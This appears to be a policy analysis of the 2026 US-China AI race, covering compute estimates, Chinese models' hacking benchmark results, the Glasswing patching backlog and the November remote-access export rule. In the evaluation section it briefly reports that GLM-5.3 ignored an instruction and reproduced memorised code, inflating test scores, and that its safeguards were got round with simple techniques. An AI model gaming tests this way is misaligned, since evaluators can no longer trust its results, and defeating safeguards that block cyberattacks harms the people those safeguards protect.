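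Horinger is a good test of Huang's argument because Huawei built it to take advantage of abundant energy. It is one of China's largest AI data centres but has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Under the worked example's assumptions, Colossus 2 could complete the 36-day run in two and a half days.

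Huang's point about networking is stronger. When Patel raised memory bandwidth, Huang answered that "Huawei is a networking company" and could connect many weak chips into one large computer. Epoch agrees that networking is arguably where Huawei competes best. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's usual rack. The larger system can hold bigger models because the chips pool their memory. At one byte per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model needs 10 terabytes, about the combined memory of 80 Ascend 910C chips.

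Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026 and one of 15,488 a year later. At this size, Huawei can no longer give every chip full-speed access to every other. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for distant ones passes through shared connections that may become congested. Engineers can work around this by keeping most traffic between neighbouring chips, which suits models that divide their parameters into many "experts" and use only a few for each token, as many leading models do. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well its largest systems work.

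Networking therefore helps Huawei get more out of its chips and makes a large training run on 7-nanometre chips much more plausible than Patel allowed, but it doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei has.

### A tenth or a hundredth

Parrack estimates the American advantage over China at about nine to one, which is consistent with Patel's figure of ten to one but not with Huang's 100 to one.

Patel was wrong, however, to attribute the figure to Chinese factories' capacity. Huawei alone makes about 4% as much compute as Nvidia. China has more compute relative to the US than this suggests, because it has other chip designers, such as Cambricon, and a stock of imported and smuggled chips, while Nvidia sells worldwide. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, relayed a South China Morning Post report that renting gave them access to about a million H100-equivalents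 in 2026, more than Huawei's entire production.

Estimates of the gap depend heavily on what analysts count. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. This implies a gap of more than 200 to one, far wider than Epoch's 25 to one. Epoch gets nearly 200 to one for 2026 and about 100 to one for 2028 if it counts only chips with Chinese-made HBM. Huang's hundredfold advantage might be defensible on that basis, but it would mean China is severely short of AI chips, the opposite of what he was arguing.

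ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure because software and memory also affect how much work a chip does. Nvidia is well ahead on software at least, so the practical American advantage may be somewhat greater than nine to one.

China makes so few AI chips that a large sale would significantly increase its total compute. Tang and Tran cite an estimate of just under a million licensed H200 exports. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so those exports would exceed what Epoch expects Huawei to produce in the whole year. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would exceed what China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. These figures are the best support for Patel's claim that sales would add to China's compute rather than just replace Huawei's chips.

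National totals exaggerate the gap between leading American and Chinese laboratories. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest is used for other work, such as recommending videos or running smaller companies' models. No American developer can use the whole national stock, but Beijing might order Chinese companies to pool their compute. The full pool would match the compute of an American laboratory with a ninth of the American total. However, China's chips are spread over many sites and busy with other work, so Beijing could use only part of them for one model.

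Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to one between individual laboratories is therefore more useful than the national ratio for estimating a head start. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, Parrack's ratio implies a head start of about 16 months, compared with 30 for the national ratio. The shorter estimate is much closer to Amodei's guess of six to 12 months.

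## How long the American lead lasted, and how defenders used it

Chinese developers came close to Mythos Preview much sooner than their chip supply would suggest. In August 2026 Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model, which American evaluators put four to seven months behind the best models at hacking. Parrack's estimate of the compute gap between leading laboratories had implied a head start of about 16 months.

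During those months, defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found about 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, but Anthropic knew of patches for only 629.

### Three Chinese models in one summer

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, ten weeks after the Mythos announcement. Soon afterwards, *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in which researchers said GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, found it as good as leading American models at discovering and investigating flaws.

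However, Mythos Preview had stood out for writing exploits as well as finding flaws. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* concluded that the results did not show GLM-5.2 matching Mythos Preview at exploits or complete attacks. Even in Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, while Claude Opus, running inside Graphistry's own software, solved 35.

In July, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, and Mythos Preview reached 57%. CAISI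 judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

Because ExploitBench supplies the patch, its scores also indicate the danger to people who are slow to install updates.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which includes the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. The average American score on exploits comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. GLM-5.2's score is slightly higher here than in CAISI's earlier report.

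| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited in full, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, of 10 | – | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best |

Kimi K3 never achieved a full exploit, but it completed the network attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it three times in April. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gave it access.

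The American average of 76% is well above Mythos Preview's 57%, so by July a Chinese developer could have matched Mythos Preview and still been behind.

*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research firm Irregular, found that GLM-5.2 did best on short technical tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3, the newer model, was much more reliable over long attacks because it kept track of what it had done and recovered from mistakes. But neither model produced a verified success in the hardest set of tests, which required original research on real targets.

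GLM-5.3 came closer. When Z.ai announced it on 14 August, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes what testers found afterwards:

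- In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.
- In Irregular's test, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

Anthropic has a stake in the results of its tests, since finding a Chinese model dangerous helps its case for chip controls. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to, which can inflate scores on tests that check only the final answer.

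Jie Tang forecast that a Chinese model would match Mythos by the end of the year. By September, Z.ai had nearly fulfilled that forecast, as measured by Anthropic's exploit test. The results for 360's flaw-hunting system don't help in judging the forecast, because they come from 360 itself.

### Four months or seven

AsiaOne reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems. Epoch AI estimates a longer gap in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 ranks first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking ability, but the best closed models had reached its level six to seven months earlier.

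To turn test scores into months, evaluators put every model on one scale and look for the date when the best models had the score that the Chinese model has now. CAISI builds its scale with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. This lets it compare models that took different tests. On CAISI's scale, a gap of 400 points changes the odds of solving a task tenfold:

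ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If the stronger model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points below it solves the same task about 9% of the time.

The two estimates lead to different conclusions about Tang's forecast. On NIST's estimate of a four-month lag, GLM-5.3 matched American models from mid-April, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it had roughly caught up with that model. On Epoch's estimate of six to seven months, it matched only models from January or February and had not caught up. Such estimates can depend on very few tests. For example, CAISI's rating of Kimi K3 used only ExploitBench, so it reflects skill at attacking a single program.

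In early December 2026, the best available estimate was still that new Chinese models arrive four to seven months behind American developers. That range overlaps only the low end of Amodei's May guess of six to 12 months, and it is well short of the 12-month minimum Anthropic wanted. The gap can be larger on a given day because it grows until the next Chinese release. By early December, about eight to 11 months had passed since American models first reached the ability that GLM-5.3 showed in August. A newer or unreleased Chinese model may have closed some of that gap.

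In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If NIST is right, Z.ai needed less than three months. Z.ai's safeguards would not have preserved much of the head start either, because GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular gave it, and Anthropic got around its protections with fairly simple techniques.

### How Chinese developers caught up

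Z.ai credits its own training methods. In an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stages of training. If so, Z.ai greatly improved its model's hacking ability in two months without training a new base model, which would help explain how a laboratory short of chips caught up so fast. But post-training also takes compute, and Chinese companies supplement their own chips with rented and smuggled ones.

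Z.ai's account is also consistent with distillation, since a developer can use a stronger model's outputs in post-training. Axios reports that researchers at Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 was an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models.

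In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The hacking tests fit the second view better. Because American models were restricted, Chinese developers should have had few expert exploits to copy. This could be why Kimi K3 did so badly at full exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation. But GLM-5.3 then nearly equalled Mythos in Anthropic's exploit test. Copying could have improved GLM-5.3's general programming, which helps with hacking, but Z.ai probably had to teach it much of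 the rest.

A distilled model can outperform the one it learned from. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test of ten scenarios in which models had to find and exploit flaws the testers had already discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai had allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6.

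Which policy would lengthen the American lead depends partly on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. If most of it does, American companies could slow them down by watching for customers who collect outputs in bulk. Restricting their compute should have more effect if they progress mainly by running their own experiments.

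### What Glasswing found and what developers fixed

Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity.

In October Anthropic raised the total to at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) notes that the figures came from a survey of only some partners and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. It gives no total for the flaws partners had fixed.

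Some defenders made encouraging progress. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Companies that used Anthropic's code-scanning product with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies were mostly repairing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade anyone else to act.

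Open-source software depends much more on volunteers, and here there is a running count. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November:

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
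| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

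People are the bottleneck at every stage. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce the flaws, judge how serious they are and write reports. By November these firms had checked 6,376 flaws and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 to maintainers by this route. It sent maintainers another 3,225 without the same check. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write patches and were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports.

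Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. It probably takes longer, because maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and an average of completed repairs leaves out the flaws still open.

In August Anthropic offered $35 million in Claude credits to groups that help maintainers secure their software, with patching as one of the priorities. AI-written patches could ease the labour shortage, but they can also introduce new risks, according to findings from the security companies 1Password and Veracode cited by The Hacker News, so people still have to review them.

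In October, Anthropic widened access again with three tiers for vetted security professionals and moved Glasswing members into the one with the fewest safeguards. In a test of 50 attack tasks, the safeguards in the lowest tier, which is for purely defensive work, stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 46. In the tier above, for people with permission to attack the systems they test, the safeguards stopped none, and the model completed 34. A defender in the lowest tier can therefore have a model analyse a flaw but often can't have it demonstrate a complete attack, though a demonstration might help persuade a reluctant manager to pay for a repair.

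### Doubts about the count

The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic asks people to trust data they can't check.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compared the severity ratings in Anthropic's public ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Outside reviewers had agreed closely with Claude's ratings in April, but maintainers know better whether an attacker can reach the faulty code.

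VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, about a third of the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used by a huge number of applications, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all low-severity, and had yet to assess nine.

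These problems suggest that there are fewer dangerous open-source flaws than Anthropic's totals indicate, but the number of repairs is not necessarily inflated to the same degree. Garrity himself counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public register of software flaws, twice the number the ledger marked as fixed. Anthropic says it misses some patches because maintainers release them without an announcement.

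### Sulmeyer's six-month test

In April, Michael Sulmeyer proposed judging defenders' use of their head start by whether they fixed thousands of serious flaws within six months, a period that ended in early October.

Open-source maintainers failed the test. Almost a month after the deadline, the November count included only 629 known patches, for flaws of every severity. The count was 421 in early September, soon after Z.ai had planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights. Even if Anthropic had missed as many patches as it found, the September total would have been below 1,000.

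Glasswing's commercial partners probably passed this test. If they and the maintainers fixed just a tenth of the 33,000 serious flaws, they made more than 3,000 repairs. Large software companies have the staff to fix flaws in their own products and a strong reason to do so. But this is an inference from the flaws they found. Anthropic could settle it by asking partners how many flaws they had fixed and how long each repair took.

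A company can also pass Sulmeyer's test while its customers remain exposed. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and acknowledges that users may not have installed it. GLM-5.3 makes the delay before users install a fix more dangerous, because attackers can run the model on their own machines and use published patches to find the flaws they fix.

### How to tell whether attacks became harder

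Repairs hinder attackers only if the remaining flaws take more effort to find or use. Researchers could test this by having the same model search the latest version of the same software every few months, on the same budget. If it found fewer serious flaws each time, the supply of those flaws would be shrinking. The model has to stay the same because a better one could find more flaws even in safer software.

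Duplicate discoveries can also help show whether patching meaningfully reduces the supply of flaws available to attackers. VulnCheck found that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, and attributes this to Anthropic reporting flaws too slowly. But if other people independently found many of the same flaws, attackers can probably find them too, and each patch removes something an attacker might have used. If searches rarely overlapped, the supply of flaws would be so large that a few hundred patches would hardly reduce it. Anthropic could help distinguish these cases by publishing which duplicates came from outside researchers and which came from its own repeated searches.

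Data on real attacks are harder to interpret. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only 2 of the 442 flaws it tracked, and takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The same figure could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before anyone could use them. Researchers can learn more by comparing organisations that had Mythos with similar ones that did not, as Mosk did, especially if they can also see how quickly each group installs patches.

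The most direct evidence of better defence would be attackers succeeding less often or having to spend more on each break-in. The price of a working zero-day is one indication, since it should rise if useful flaws become scarce. But cheaper AI searches for flaws could lower the price at the same time, so a stable price might hide an improvement in defence.

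## What happened to the chip trade: licensed sales, rented chips and smuggling

In April, Patel and Huang argued about the effects of large licensed sales of Nvidia chips to China, but those sales never happened. Beijing kept most of the licensed H200s out of the country, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. Meanwhile, Chinese developers rented American chips in foreign data centres, and smugglers brought others into China. The main American rule of the year, published on 19 November 2026, addressed these two routes.

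### Ten approved buyers

By the Beijing summit in mid-May, the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Lenovo, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or up to about 750,000 in all. The Next Web reported that none of them had received any chips, although BIS had opened these sales to case-by-case review four months earlier.

Some chips reached China over the summer. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. That was just over 2% of the company's data-centre revenue for the quarter, which Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts at $107.6 billion.

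On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. It made little difference to Nvidia's prospects, because the company forecast about $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter without any such sales.

AsiaOne reports that Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. The buyers had US approval, so American licensing can't explain most of the shortfall.

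The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales had included all of them, they would have sold for about $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. At an assumed price of $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

If the estimate is roughly right, the chips in Hong Kong that Beijing gave up would equal about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

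### What the stalled sales show about lock-in

Huang wanted to sell in China partly to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's technology. In October 2025, before the January rule, he said Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had already fallen from 95% to zero.

That collapse alone is weak evidence about lock-in, because Chinese companies may still prefer Nvidia's chips. American controls had barred them from buying its best chips since 2022, and Beijing had discouraged them from buying the weaker ones Nvidia designed for them.

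The months after January 2026 are a better test, because Washington was then willing to license a good chip and Beijing became the main obstacle. Nvidia's sales still did not recover. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that this is because Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Mowshowitz had predicted in April that Beijing would restrict Nvidia's sales whenever they threatened Huawei, which is close to what happened.

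Chinese developers seem attached to Nvidia, however. They kept renting its chips abroad, and some paid smugglers for them, partly because the chips are faster than Huawei's and presumably also because the software is familiar. Huang was probably right that Chinese programmers are reluctant to leave Nvidia, but if he thought their reluctance would secure the market, he was wrong, because the Chinese government could overrule them.

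Huang also claimed that Nvidia's sales would hurt Chinese chipmakers in the long run, and Beijing's behaviour supports him. Chinese officials would have had little reason to hold back scarce chips unless they believed this too. But that belief led them to keep Nvidia out, so Washington could not have used H200 sales to hold Huawei back for long.

China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, before America imposed controls in 2022, so it would probably have tried to replace Nvidia eventually even without them. The controls did make the case for Chinese chips more urgent, and a defender of Huang could argue that they are the reason Beijing wants self-sufficiency and that an open trade would have kept Chinese companies dependent.

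Patel's claim that each additional chip helps Chinese developers has hardly been tested, because so few licensed chips arrived. Ten thousand H200s would take most of a year to complete the 10²⁶-operation training run in the earlier example, but they would be much more useful for experiments and for serving customers.

### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company could also buy chips for a subsidiary in another country. BIS closed this route on 17 November 2023, when it began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated. The requirement also covers Macau and the other countries in "Country Group D:5", the US list of arms-embargoed countries.

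Two later changes made it unclear whether the requirement still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and moved most of the 2023 requirement into the same section of the regulations. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. As the law firm Crowell & Moring explains, exporters then wondered whether BIS had also suspended the 2023 requirement.

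On 31 May 2026, BIS answered in guidance that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed, and that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covered only sales that didn't involve companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries. An exporter therefore still needed a licence to send Blackwell chips to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example. Baker McKenzie had read the rules the same way in January.

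The guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators whose activities complied with the export regulations to keep using, storing and servicing chips already in place "until further notice". Crowell & Moring advised companies that might have broken the rules to consider reporting themselves to BIS. The ambiguity had lasted a year, long enough for a lot of hardware to be sold.

### Renting instead of buying

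The May guidance did not cover remote access. A Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could buy Blackwell chips and rent them to a Chinese developer that would have needed a licence to buy them.

This was legal because of how BIS defined an export. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

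Strong Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to the gap because people wanted to know what hardware they were trained on. Technopolis News says that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the publication that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. The evidence it offers doesn't support a claim about every leading model, and Meituan says it trained a large model on Chinese chips. Still, outsiders have estimated that Chinese companies could rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026, far more than they received through licensed sales.

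The investment bank Jefferies forecast that restricting remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, Technopolis News reports. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were running at less than $10 billion a year when they stopped. Some of the forecast loss may come from customers unconnected to China who are put off by the paperwork, but Jefferies evidently thought that Chinese demand reached Nvidia mostly through other countries.

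### The November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), appeared on 16 November and took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means it takes effect before the public comments on it.

Its main provision requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips abroad to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre supplying a large amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or an embargoed country. In export law, "knowing" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so sellers can't avoid the requirement simply by not asking. BIS will consider applications case by case.

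The licence requirement still applies to a chip after its first sale. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later signs up a Chinese AI company. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that this change of use can itself require a licence, even if the data centre's owner had no part in the original export.

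BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the score it also uses to classify individual chips. The score for one chip is:

processing performance = trillions of operations a second × bits in each number

An H100 or H200 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 16,000. The threshold therefore equals about 750 of these chips, or fewer of the newer Blackwells.

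The threshold is low enough to prevent a Chinese developer from training a leading model in one place without a licence. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. But at the earlier rough estimate of 200 chips per thousand agents, they could run nearly 4,000 AI hacking agents. An attacker could also split its agents among several data centres below the threshold, because agents attacking different targets have little need to communicate. The rule is therefore much better at stopping training than at stopping a modest hacking campaign. A campaign of a million agents would need about 270 such sites, which would be hard to set up unnoticed.

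BIS anticipated that developers might split a training run in the same way. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold also applies to "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share work and copy data as a unified whole. A company with several sites may therefore have to add their Chinese business together.

The rule's second major provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present an unusually high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. If a government tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from that country or make it harder for the country to obtain chips.

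There are two large exemptions:

- Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need the new licence for the five countries. Someone must still report the shipments, every month according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.
- The limit on serving Chinese companies doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users.

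BIS says recommender systems don't pose the same security threat. That is true of the systems themselves, but a Chinese company that rents chips for recommendations could free its own chips for training. A data-centre operator would also have to work out whether a customer was really running a recommender system, and might not be able to see the customer's code.

BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the manufacturer can show they are not. The rule also gives manufacturers fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country to which chip exports need a licence. This should make it harder for a Chinese company to have restricted chips made abroad in another firm's name. Finally, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which had caused the confusion over subsidiaries.

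The parts of the rule start at different times:

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Licences for new shipments to data centres above the threshold | 19 November 2026 |
| Licences for shipments to the five countries | 19 November 2026 |
| End of the grace period for qualifying shipments already on their way | 30 days later |
| End of public comments | 19 January 2027 |
| Deadline for data centres that already served Chinese companies to get a licence | 90 days after the start, or 17 February 2027 |

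In early December, an existing data centre could still be serving large Chinese customers while it applied for a licence. It is too early to look for an effect on Chinese models. BIS could approve many of these applications or almost none, and its decisions will be the first test of the rule.

### Objections to the rule

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule, saying in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The rule is less absolute, since it lets BIS grant licences.

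The law firm Morrison Foerster criticized the rule for making "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote users were legal. Companies that had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could now face an investigation for business they believed BIS had allowed. The firm also suggested that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds linked sites together.

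The effect on other countries may be a more serious objection. A data centre in Singapore that wants both Chinese customers and Nvidia's chips must now get a licence or give up one of them. Technopolis News suggests that some will turn to rival chipmakers and that Nvidia will lose market share, as Huang had warned for years. For now, though, Huawei is a poor alternative because it can't meet demand in China. Kress also pointed to a backlog of orders for Nvidia's newer chips. While it lasts, Nvidia can sell other customers the chips meant for a data centre with Chinese tenants.

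Businesses reacted before anyone could test the rule in practice. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. If these reports are accurate, the rule may deter more trade than it forbids, because lenders and suppliers would rather lose business than risk breaking it.

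The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also led the AI talks with China, so his department's role in the rule suggests that he did not regard tighter controls as incompatible with those talks.

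### How much smuggling there is

Analysts look for signs of chip smuggling in indirect evidence such as trade records. Nanos and colleagues compare China's customs statistics with those of Taiwan, where the chips in most AI servers come from. China's recorded imports of Taiwanese servers are worth 75 times the server exports to China that Taiwan reports.

Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it. If a trader sends a Taiwanese server to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The mismatch therefore shows that a lot of Taiwanese hardware reaches China through other countries. That hardware isn't necessarily illegal, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

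The SemiAnalysis researchers use prices to separate AI servers from ordinary ones. They divide the value of the shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia by the number of units and get an average of $350,000 to $450,000, a price they argue only AI hardware reaches. The average rose sharply in 2026 and passed the average for servers going to the United States. They estimate that the trade they can detect in public statistics was worth at least about $11 billion for the year.

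This is good evidence that expensive AI servers are reaching China through Southeast Asia, and the price test rules out the most obvious innocent explanation. The evidence doesn't show which chips are in a particular server or whether the exporter had a licence. Licensed H200s also come from Taiwan, so a careful count would have to exclude them. But even if the $11 billion included all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales, most of the total would remain unexplained.

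Smuggled goods appear in official statistics because Chinese customs officers have no duty to enforce the American export law that these shipments would break.

SemiAnalysis's larger estimate is that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million chips. That would add more to China's compute than all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026, though the Nvidia chips may have arrived over several years.

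Public trade data support only part of this estimate. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips. The rest of the estimate depends on private sources and a chip supply-chain model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest flow is re-exports from the United States, which the figures for Southeast Asia would miss. The estimate could therefore be too low as well as too high.

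If the smuggling estimate is even half right, the common picture of China's chip shortage needs some revision. Half a million smuggled chips would be several times the number Nvidia sold under licence, which would help explain how Chinese laboratories stayed within a few months of American ones. It would also mean that American export controls were much stricter on paper than in practice, so the results of 2026 are a poor guide to what well-enforced controls would achieve.

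### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

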